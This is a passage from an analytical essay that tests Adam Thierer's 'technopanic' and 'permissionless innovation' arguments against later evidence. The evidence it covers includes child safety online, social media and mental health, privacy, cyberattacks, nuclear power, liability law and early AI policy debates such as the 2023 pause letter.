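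Thierer's main evidence against the panic was a 2002 study for the Justice Department. It estimated that 150,200 children had been abducted, mostly by relatives, and that only 115 of these cases, less than a tenth of a percent, were "stereotypical kidnappings", in which a stranger or slight acquaintance kills the child, demands a ransom or intends to keep the child. But the study came out before MySpace existed, so it could not measure the effect of social networks. Later figures support Thierer. Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak estimated in 2016 that there had been 105 such kidnappings in 2011, about as many as in the late 1990s, although most teenagers had joined a social network by then.

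Thierer also pointed out, correctly, that nobody can snatch a child through a screen, and the predator panic was wrong about kidnapping. But his kidnapping statistics could not have revealed the danger of sextortion, in which a stranger persuades a teenager to send a sexual picture and then demands money to keep it private. American investigators received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023, and linked at least 20 suicides to it.

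### Social media and mental health

The paper also makes the broader claim that there is "no evidence" the internet causes society greater problems than earlier technologies did. In support, Thierer cited his own 2006 paper on falling rates of youth crime, drug use, teenage births and suicide. The suicide trend has since reversed. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021. The share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021.

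These trends don't prove that social media caused the change, just as the earlier decline didn't prove that the internet was harmless. Studies that compare similar people with and without access provide better evidence. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students at American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as when people lose a job. Allcott and colleagues paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved very little, by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram.

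Orben and Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, whose "moral panic wheel" Thierer had borrowed, pooled 27 social media experiments and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks. They argued that the short breaks may only produce withdrawal, while the longer ones seem to help.

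The experiments mostly involve adults and college students, so they provide little evidence about a 13-year-old who spends five hours a day on TikTok. A small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority. The size of the danger seems unsettled. Governments have acted anyway, and since December 2025 Australia has required the main platforms to keep out children under 16.

### Gmail and privacy

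Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage, when Yahoo, the market leader, offered less than 10 megabytes. It paid for this by scanning messages for keywords and showing matching advertisements. Privacy groups said Google would be reading people's mail, and three of them wrote to California's attorney general. Thierer notes that regulators left the service alone, users got used to it, and Gmail had about 425 million users by mid-2012. He suggests that a ban on scanning might have deprived everyone of Gmail.

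This example has held up well, since no serious injury to users from Gmail's scanning of their emails has come to light. His suggestion about a ban is harder to assess. Google stopped using the content of emails to personalise advertisements in 2017, and Gmail remained free. But by then the company had plenty of other information about its users, and it may well have needed the scanning to make the service worth offering in 2004.

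Other privacy fears have a mixed record. Some people likened radio-frequency tags on goods to the biblical "mark of the beast", but that fear faded, as Thierer says. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, the kind of leak that privacy groups had predicted. There is little evidence, though, that the firm used the data to change an election result.

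Thierer was too confident about location data. In 2011 critics attacked Apple and Google over location records kept by their phones, and he replied that the companies weren't sharing the data with others. A large trade in location data from phone apps developed anyway. In 2021 a Catholic news site used such data to trace a senior American priest's use of a gay dating app, and he resigned.

He also wrote, wrongly, that even the worst data breaches "pose no direct threat to life or health". In 2020 a blackmailer threatened thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, saying he would publish their therapy notes. In 2025 a gunman murdered the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and investigators found that he had listed websites that sell people's home addresses. Such murders are rare, though, and nothing has happened that deserves the name "privacy Chernobyl",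 which Thierer rightly mocked.

### The water pump and the attacks that followed

In November 2011 Russian hackers were wrongly blamed for burning out a pump at a water utility in Springfield, Illinois. A state intelligence centre had issued a report on the supposed intrusion, a blogger made the claim public, and the *Washington Post* put it in a headline. Representative Jim Langevin, who was sponsoring a bill to regulate utilities, called it a possible attack that should be "a real wakeup call". Federal investigators then found that a contractor had logged in to check the system while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical reason.

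The same thing may have happened in 2021, when a Florida sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison Oldsmar's water supply. The former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. Thierer's advice to wait for the investigation is good.

His judgment of the wider danger from cyberattacks has held up less well. In December 2015 hackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on the computers it infected. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting package to companies around the world, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Merck, the drug company, lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and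 the shipping line Maersk up to $300 million.

In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the government recovered. The criminals had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The main lesson of the Illinois case was also about remote access, since a man in Russia had been able to log in to the controls of an American water utility. The weakness that worried Langevin existed, even though he cited the wrong incident.

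Attacks have also killed people, though far fewer than died at Pearl Harbor or on September 11, the comparisons Thierer objected to. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly and disabled patients from 2016 to 2021.

Recovery has often been quick, which supports Thierer's case for resilience. Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Maersk recovered partly by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the only surviving copy of the data it needed to rebuild its network. It is hard to say whether the regulation he opposed would have prevented these attacks. A rule requiring a second proof of identity at login might have stopped the Colonial attack. NotPetya used a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency, so the American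 government contributed to the problem in that case.

### The sampling problem

Even if all of Thierer's examples had held up, they would not show how often alarms about technology are false, because he chose them to illustrate panic. To measure that rate, someone would have to collect alarms without knowing how they turned out and then count the false ones.

The blog Astral Codex Ten objects to the argument that AI must be safe because earlier generations worried needlessly about things like coffee. Finding a false alarm after looking for one is almost no evidence that AI is safe, since everyone already knew there had been some. The person making the argument could also have listed tobacco or leaded petrol, which people worried about too little.

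Leaded petrol is a particularly awkward case for the theory of technopanics because the early alarm about it looked like a technopanic. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the lead additive. Newspapers called it "loony gas", professors issued warnings, and several cities and states banned it. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by a combined 824 million points. A British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its asbestos ban in 1999.

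These cases have the opposite bias, because a list of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings are true. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of such cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, include a chapter on lead in petrol.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair sample, because his cases were not picked for their outcome. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, describes his book of the same name, in which he judged 31 health controversies from 1948 to 1971 with decades of hindsight. An earlier researcher had collected the cases. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The sample is small and old, and it leaves out warnings that never reached the newspapers. It also concerns health hazards such as asbestos, DDT and thalidomide, which may be a poor guide to software.

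Mazur also found that warnings hyped by journalists or campaigners were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. But warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from officials or citizen groups. If this holds for information technology, much of the evidence Thierer collected, such as lurid headlines and comparisons with Pearl Harbor, has little bearing on whether a danger is real.

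### A worked example

The base rate, the share of alarms that are true, greatly affects what one should infer from signs of panic. The same is true of medical tests. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a test that catches every case of a disease and wrongly flags only 1 percent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of having it.

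Imagine that 90 percent of false alarms about technology come with signs of panic, and so do 60 percent of true ones. (These numbers are invented, and they are generous to Thierer, since Mazur found no such difference.) Now take 100 alarms:

| | If 10 alarms are true | If 58 are true, as in Mazur's sample |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms with signs of panic | 6 | about 35 |
| False alarms with signs of panic | 81 | about 38 |
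| Chance that a panicky alarm is true | 7% | 48% |

The same level of panic justifies dismissing most alarms if few of them prove right, but investigating nearly all of them if many do. A list of famous false alarms doesn't show how often alarms prove right.

A low probability also isn't enough to decide policy, because the size of the harm matters too. A precaution that would prevent the whole harm is worth its cost if the harm exceeds the cost divided by the probability. At a probability of 7 percent, the harm must be more than about 14 times the cost, and at 48 percent, more than about twice. Few people would accept a 7 percent chance of a disaster, even though the same chance of a minor nuisance is a good reason to do nothing.

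### The 88 claimed false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics of precaution had put forward as mistaken regulations. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had first published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

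They searched the literature, interviewed experts in industry, universities and think tanks, and compared each claim with reviews by scientific bodies. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. Four cases met both conditions.

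| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were limits on food irradiation, a response to a maize disease in 1971, and the American swine flu programme of 1976. The government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It spent over $100 million and suspended the campaign after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

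Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that many of the critics' favourite examples are bad ones. They started with cases that somebody had complained about rather than a sample of all precautionary rules, so they can't say what share of those rules are mistaken. When the editors of the agency's first volume asked industry for examples of needless precaution, they received no suitable ones. That is also weak evidence, since companies may have had little reason to help.

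By definition, an alarm that led to no regulation cannot be a false positive, so the Gmail dispute, the water pump and the failed predator bill would all drop out of the count. So would the MMR scare, although it led British parents to leave children unvaccinated. A false positive also requires high confidence that there is no risk, which puts every unresolved case, including genetically modified crops, in the "jury" category. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had also called risks "real" where nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Their table lists the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk, while American regulators regard it as safe. Even when a risk is real, the costs of regulating it can exceed the benefits.

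Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that some industries and think tanks complain about over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. That may be true, but the complaints could still be right, as could the warnings of people who Thierer says profit from fear.

### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

The best reply to the sampling objection is that it overlooks the harm caution can do. Asbestos victims can be identified from medical records, but when a regulation prevents a useful technology, the people the technology would have helped never find out, and researchers may have no case to put on a list. A count of known mistakes would then understate the harm done by precaution. The American National Academies have made a related point about risk assessment, that cautious assumptions protect people only if acting on them has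 no large opportunity costs and creates no significant new risks.

Nuclear power is the strongest example. John Graham, a critic cited by Hansen and Tickner, argued that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania halted construction of new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Air pollution from these fuels routinely kills people. Kharecha and Hansen (a climate scientist, not the Hansen of the false-alarm study) estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

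Hansen and Tickner answer that economics stopped the American reactors. By September 1974, well before the accident, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner add that critics who discuss only accidents and radiation leaks forget nuclear waste.

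The dates are a good argument against blaming Three Mile Island for everything. But precaution was still partly responsible, since stricter safety rules were one reason reactors became so expensive to build. Hansen and Tickner also count the high price of nuclear electricity as a reason for caution. This seems odd, because the price is a reason for a utility not to build a reactor but doesn't make the fear of radiation more justified.

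Germany and Japan provide a cleaner test, because after the 2011 Fukushima accident both countries shut down reactors that were already running. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. In Japan, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that electricity prices rose, people heated their homes less, and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident's radiation is known to have killed.

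## Permissionless innovation becomes a general rule, 2014 to 2021

The technopanics paper left policymakers to judge each alarm separately, which requires some estimate of the danger. Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) proposed a rule for cases where nobody has a good estimate. Mercatus published the short book and, in 2016, an enlarged edition.

### A default for all technology

Thierer starts from what he calls the "permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. One answer is the precautionary principle, which he defines in its strongest form. The other is permissionless innovation, under which people may try new technologies and business models by default, unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Any problems that arise "can be addressed later".

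Thierer repeats his causes of technopanic almost unchanged in the book, now to explain why people want precaution. But the rule does not depend on showing that there is a technopanic. An opponent of a law against delivery drones, for example, no longer has to show that the law's supporters are panicking, only that they have not proved their case. The burden of proof is therefore very important, because neither side can prove much about a really new technology, and the side with the burden loses.

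Privacy was an early test of permissionless innovation. In August 2013 Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told companies not to collect or keep personal information "unnecessary to an identified purpose", since nobody can misuse data that nobody has collected. In *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*, Thierer (2014) objected that such rules treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". In the book he adds that spam filters, translation tools and live traffic services came partly from new uses of data that companies already held. Ramirez's rule would have prevented some leaks and also some useful products. It is hard to say which would have mattered more, and Thierer would allow companies to collect the data by default.

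Thierer wanted the rule to apply very widely. *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist for policymakers that he wrote with Wilt, recommends it as "the lodestar for all future policy pronouncements and decisions". He is more modest in *Does “Permissionless Innovation” Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), where he says most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate". He also concedes that the precautionary principle comes in many versions, often less rigid than its critics suggest, and that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm. These concessions are fair, but they make the book's choice between two opposite visions less useful, since most regulation lies between them.

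### From network engineers to the Clinton administration

Thierer did not coin the phrase "permissionless innovation" and could not find out who did. Some people credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who said it was easier to ask forgiveness than permission. She does not seem to have used the phrase, and Thierer thinks she was talking about bosses and other authorities in general.

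Among internet engineers the idea was partly technical. The internet carries packets of data without checking what they are for, so anyone can start a new service without asking the companies that run the network. Tim Berners-Lee launched the World Wide Web this way. In 2012 Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, credited permissionless innovation for the network's economic benefits. Cerf worried about private gatekeepers as well as governments, while Thierer's version of the idea is mainly about permission from the government. Cerf supported net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular services, and Thierer opposed them. The engineers' idea could therefore justify a regulation that kept network owners from making others ask permission.

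Thierer notes that the internet was not always so open. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial messages over ARPAnet, the internet's government-funded forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". Commercial use began in earnest only in the early 1990s. Thierer considers the earlier restriction an enormous opportunity cost, which people overlooked because they had never had online shops or search engines.

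Thierer's main precedent for a better policy is the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997). It said that "the private sector should lead", that governments should "avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce", and that any law should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". He groups it with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, and a 1998 act that blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet. A Democratic president and a Republican Congress agreed on these policies, so they were not partisan at the time. This history does not establish whether they caused America's later success online.

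The *Framework* provides weaker support for applying the rule beyond the internet. Another of its principles was that governments should recognise the internet's unique qualities, so it justified light regulation partly by how the internet differed from other industries. Thierer sees "no reason" to confine the approach to information and extends it to drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and medical devices.

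One reason for caution is that mistakes with physical products can do more harm. A programmer can usually repair a broken website the same day, but a faulty medical device may kill the patient. Thierer has a good answer for driverless cars: delaying them also leads to deaths. More than 30,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, and researchers blamed driver error for over 90 percent of crashes. A driverless car that was safer than a human driver would save lives even if it sometimes killed someone, so it would be wrong to wait until it was perfect. But engineers have to find out whether it is safer, partly by testing it on roads that other people are using.

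### Paying for harm afterwards

Thierer would deal with most harms after they happen. Under tort law, a company needs no permission to sell a product but must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable. As in the 2012 paper, he also relies on other existing laws, the Federal Trade Commission and social norms. As an example of a social norm, he describes friends who stack their phones on a restaurant table and make the first person to touch one pay the bill.

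He had already recommended that technology rules expire unless renewed, and the book proposes a maximum of two years. As a warning, he cites Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone company that waited 18 months for federal regulators to confirm that the rules for telephone companies did not apply to it. Skype's founders went ahead without asking, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story comes from the company's own lawyer, but it does show how a favourable ruling can arrive too late.

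The enlarged edition, *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), argues for shielding websites and other online intermediaries from "punishing liability" for what their users do. This exception is hard to reconcile with this reliance on lawsuits. Thierer would hold the wrongdoers themselves responsible, but if the victim can't find them or they can't pay, the victim goes uncompensated for a harm that no earlier rule prevented.

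The economist Steven Shavell had compared liability with safety regulation in 1984. He argued that liability works well when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create. It works badly when companies could not pay for all the harm they might do or would probably escape a lawsuit. Thierer relies heavily on the first point. The second is a problem for him because companies are least able to pay for the largest harms. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion in court, even if it causes $1 trillion of damage.

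Other scholars have asked who bears the risk while a company learns from its mistakes. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona had welcomed Uber's cars after California insisted that the company get a permit. Thierer calls this kind of move to a more permissive jurisdiction "global innovation arbitrage" and regards it as healthy pressure on governments. Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, used Herzberg's death in *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) to argue that companies were experimenting on members of the public who had never agreed to it.

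A defender could reply that human drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, and that the system Thierer recommends did respond, since Uber suspended its tests and settled with Herzberg's family. This reply is reasonable where a technology reduces the total risk to the same people, but less convincing where one group gets the benefits and another bears the risks.

Taylor Dotson, who studies technology and democracy, made a related criticism in 2015. Thierer calls his opponents "technocrats" because they want officials to direct technological change. Dotson argued that permissionless innovation is technocratic too, since it lets inventors and companies make decisions that affect everyone else. Thierer would say that customers can refuse to buy. That answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't apply to people like Herzberg, who was not Uber's customer.

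### The test for exceptions

In the first edition, Thierer said little about when precaution is justified, except that such cases were "extremely rare" in American law and mostly concerned health and safety. Readers asked about this more than anything else, so he added a section on it in 2016. He accepts that precaution may be necessary against "the threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm", but even then he speaks of "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". An accompanying table adds a fifth condition, that the harm be "highly probable".

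That fifth condition is the most restrictive. Almost everyone would support action against a highly probable catastrophe, so the disputes are mostly about unlikely ones.

"Tangible" means physical, and its opposite in the table is "psychic". This sensibly excludes complaints that a product is creepy. It is unclear how Thierer would treat a banking collapse, which is neither physical nor psychic.

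A harm that is not "immediate" is distant or has an unclear timeline. Treating such harms as less urgent makes some sense too, since people may find a remedy in the meantime. But preventing a harm sometimes requires acting long before it appears. Asbestos causes cancer decades after a worker inhales it, when it is too late for a law to protect him.

Irreversibility is a good reason for caution, because waiting preserves options that a permanent loss would remove. It can't be enough by itself, since every accidental death is irreversible. Thierer therefore combines it with "catastrophic", for which he gives no threshold. He contrasts "catastrophic" with "mundane" and "trivial", which leaves out many serious harms. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, injured about 10,000 children around 1960. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, a federal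 drug reviewer, refused to approve it until the manufacturer supplied better evidence of safety. She had the power to withhold approval because of a gap in the evidence, without proof that a catastrophe was probable.

Thierer also leaves unclear how many of the conditions a harm must meet. The main sentence lists four and the table five, but a few pages later he refers to outcomes that are "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic", as though one might be enough. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports three. Thierer's own examples fit poorly with a test that requires every condition. He mentions bazookas along with uranium, but a privately owned bazooka is not highly likely to kill anyone, and the damage would be local. He also thinks the case for prudence is easier to make for human cloning and genetic experiments because they could change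 "what it means to be human", but that harm is neither immediate nor clearly physical.

### A worked example

Suppose a new laboratory technique would speed up drug research, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of releasing a germ at some point in the next ten years that kills 10 million people. Safety rules costing $20 billion would remove 80 percent of the risk. (All these numbers are invented.)

The expected number of deaths is 10 million divided by 1,000, or 10,000. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected loss is $100 billion. The rules would cost $20 billion and prevent $80 billion of that loss, so they are well worth having.

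The conditions in Thierer's table give a different result:

| Precaution might make sense if harm is | It generally doesn't if harm is | The imaginary germ |
|---|---|---|
| highly probable | highly improbable | fails (1 in 1,000) |
| tangible | intangible | passes |
| immediate | distant or of uncertain date | fails (some time in ten years) |
| irreversible | reversible | passes |
| catastrophic | mundane or trivial | passes |

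If a harm has to meet every condition, the government should not impose the rules. But Thierer also says policymakers should use benefit-cost analysis to decide when precaution makes sense, and in this case the rules' benefits exceed their costs. On the most charitable reading, the conditions are rules of thumb, and policymakers should follow the benefit-cost analysis when the two conflict. That would permit considerably more regulation than the rest of the book suggests.

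Comparing expected costs does not always favour precaution. If the rules delayed new drugs and 7,000 patients died, the cost would rise from $20 billion to $90 billion and exceed the benefit. Thierer is right to insist on counting such losses. Even without those deaths, the rules are worth their cost only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 10,000, they would prevent just $8 billion of expected loss.

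Nobody had used the technique, so nobody could tell from experience whether the true figure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. An advocate can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, which is probably the best argument for a demanding test. But a test that requires high probability excludes every unlikely catastrophe, including those for which the evidence is good.

### Errors that nobody survives

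Thierer argues for experiment in general because people learn from failure. He cites Thomas Edison, who reportedly said that his 10,000 unsuccessful light bulbs had shown him 10,000 ways that would not work. Edison could learn from each failure because he lost only a bulb each time. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. This is the most serious philosophical objection to permissionless innovation as a rule for all technology. It does not apply to most inventions, and Thierer accepts that some harms are too catastrophic for experiment. The dispute is over how much evidence of such a harm people should need before they act.

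Cass Sunstein, whose attack on the strong precautionary principle Thierer often cites, took up that question in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argued that special measures against a catastrophe can make sense even when regulators cannot reliably estimate its probability. People tend to neglect disasters they have never seen, and a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people as another may be more than a thousand times as bad, because the survivors may be unable to rebuild. Paying extra for safety is then a form of insurance. Sunstein still wanted governments to count the costs and choose the cheapest effective measure.

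Thierer takes the name "anti-catastrophe principle" from Sunstein and cites the 2007 article in a note. But Sunstein designed his principle largely for cases in which the probability is unknown, while Thierer's version, as set out in his table, requires a high probability. Another of Thierer's sources, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, would allow precaution when irreversible damage is imminent "and/or" when scientists understand too little to agree, whereas Thierer's default is to treat such ignorance as a reason to proceed.

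Bostrom took the objection further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to careful policy. Nuclear weapons, for instance, require materials that are hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few malicious people could have destroyed city after city. People also cannot reliably undo a discovery once they have made it.

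Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and some people would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million would use an easily made bomb, laws that punish the bomber afterwards are useless. Bostrom therefore considers much stronger global governance and preventive policing, including a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them. He discusses the dangers of such a system and does not recommend building it now.

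The urn is a thought experiment, not evidence that a black ball exists. The absence of a black ball so far doesn't show that the urn is safe either, since nobody could have seen one drawn and then written about it.

Thierer replied in *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank he had joined after Mercatus. He argued that global control would fail because rival states would not give up powerful technologies while their adversaries developed them. He also argued that an authority strong enough to succeed would be a catastrophic danger. A government that could watch everyone and stop any forbidden research could also make itself impossible to remove. The 2016 book had already quoted Sunstein's warning against averting one catastrophe by steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own".

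This is a strong reply to the panopticon, and Bostrom partly agrees with it, since he listed a repressive world government among the existential risks. But a permanent global tyranny is also a distant worst case of unknown probability, so under the strict version of Thierer's test it would not justify precaution if a new technology were the cause. Thierer could say that the test applies only to inventions and that governments should always bear the burden of proof. That is a coherent political position, but it rests on distrust of state power, not on a general theory of risk.

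The reply also leaves out milder measures. For example, requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check orders for dangerous viruses does not take a world government. Neither Bostrom's most extreme remedy nor Thierer's objection to it helps much in judging whether such a rule's benefits outweigh its burdens.

### The first application to AI

Thierer applied his rule to AI several years before it became a major political issue. When the White House asked for comments on AI policy in 2016, Thierer and Castillo urged "prudence, patience, and a continuing embrace" of permissionless innovation. Thierer published the essay "The Growing AI Technopanic" in April 2017. That August he and two colleagues expanded the case into a 54-page Mercatus paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), which repeated the book's default almost word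 for word.

O'Sullivan argued in *Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI* that the "considerable" threat came from precautionary regulation, which might delay life-saving advances in health and transport. She put AI's projected economic benefits in the trillions.

The default was easier to defend for the AI of 2017 than Bostrom's objection might suggest. The systems in use translated text, recognised images and recommended films, and much of the policy debate concerned jobs, privacy and discrimination. People could observe many of those harms and correct them. It was harder to see how anyone would recognise that the technology had become dangerous enough to need a different rule. The default requires a "compelling case" but does not specify who should look for the evidence or whether companies must disclose what they find.

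Other think tanks reached similar conclusions. The Niskanen Center's *2017 Policy Priorities* opposed any single mandatory safety standard for AI and preferred self-regulation, with help from outside validators and open-source developers such as OpenAI. It also called for more public funding for research into AI's social effects. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that "hyperbolic and incorrect statements" about AI made harmful policies harder to resist. In 2017, the European Parliament had passed a resolution calling for AI and robotics research to follow the precautionary principle.

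Thierer put more weight on "soft law", meaning voluntary standards, codes of conduct and agreements that officials negotiate with companies and campaigners. He told an audience in 2017 that "all roads lead back to soft law", because technology changes faster than legislation and people cannot agree on what counts as harm. The Obama administration had already used such methods for driverless cars, drones and facial recognition. According to Technology Liberation Front, he acknowledged doubts on both sides about whether soft law was transparent, accountable or enforceable. Enforceability seems the most serious concern for a dangerous technology, since a company can usually abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

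Thierer's view of precaution also had support in the Trump administration. In January 2020 the White House budget office drafted guidance telling federal agencies not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard of safety. He welcomed it two months later in a Mercatus comment titled "OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance".

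## The argument is applied to AI, 2022 to spring 2024

Thierer left Mercatus for the R Street Institute in 2022 after 12 years, according to his R Street biography. He also sat on an AI commission set up by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In November 2022 OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Within six months thousands of people, including some of the scientists who had developed the technology, were publicly asking for AI development to slow down or stop.

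### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also wanted nobody to develop powerful AI until they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. This is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, because the developer would have to supply the evidence. More than 50,000 people signed within two months.

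The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had not signed the earlier letter. Only the letter proposed a policy, but critics often treat the two documents as one campaign.

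Thierer answered the pause letter in *On “Pausing” AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2023), writing that an AI technopanic seemed to be growing faster than any other he had covered in 31 years. In an essay with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, he argued that many AI applications would take years to reach wide use, and that laws on civil rights, consumer protection and defective products already covered them. Regulators could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". He also quoted Bloomberg's editors, who objected that nobody can ever be fully confident a technology will have only positive effects.

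The editors' objection is a good one against a demand for proof of harmlessness, but the letter's standard was manageable risk. The argument from existing law is stronger, at least for products. If hiring software discriminates, a rejected applicant can sue. But the letter was about the earlier stage of training the model, and American law had very few rules on how a company should train or test a model before releasing it.

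Thierer also discussed an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the pause letter far too weak. According to Thierer, Yudkowsky proposed that governments consider airstrikes on data centres "or even be open to the use of nuclear weapons". Thierer was right about the airstrikes, but Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. *On the FLI Open Letter*, a round-up of reactions on the forum LessWrong, records that Yudkowsky had declined to sign the pause letter, so his views are poor evidence of what its signatories wanted.

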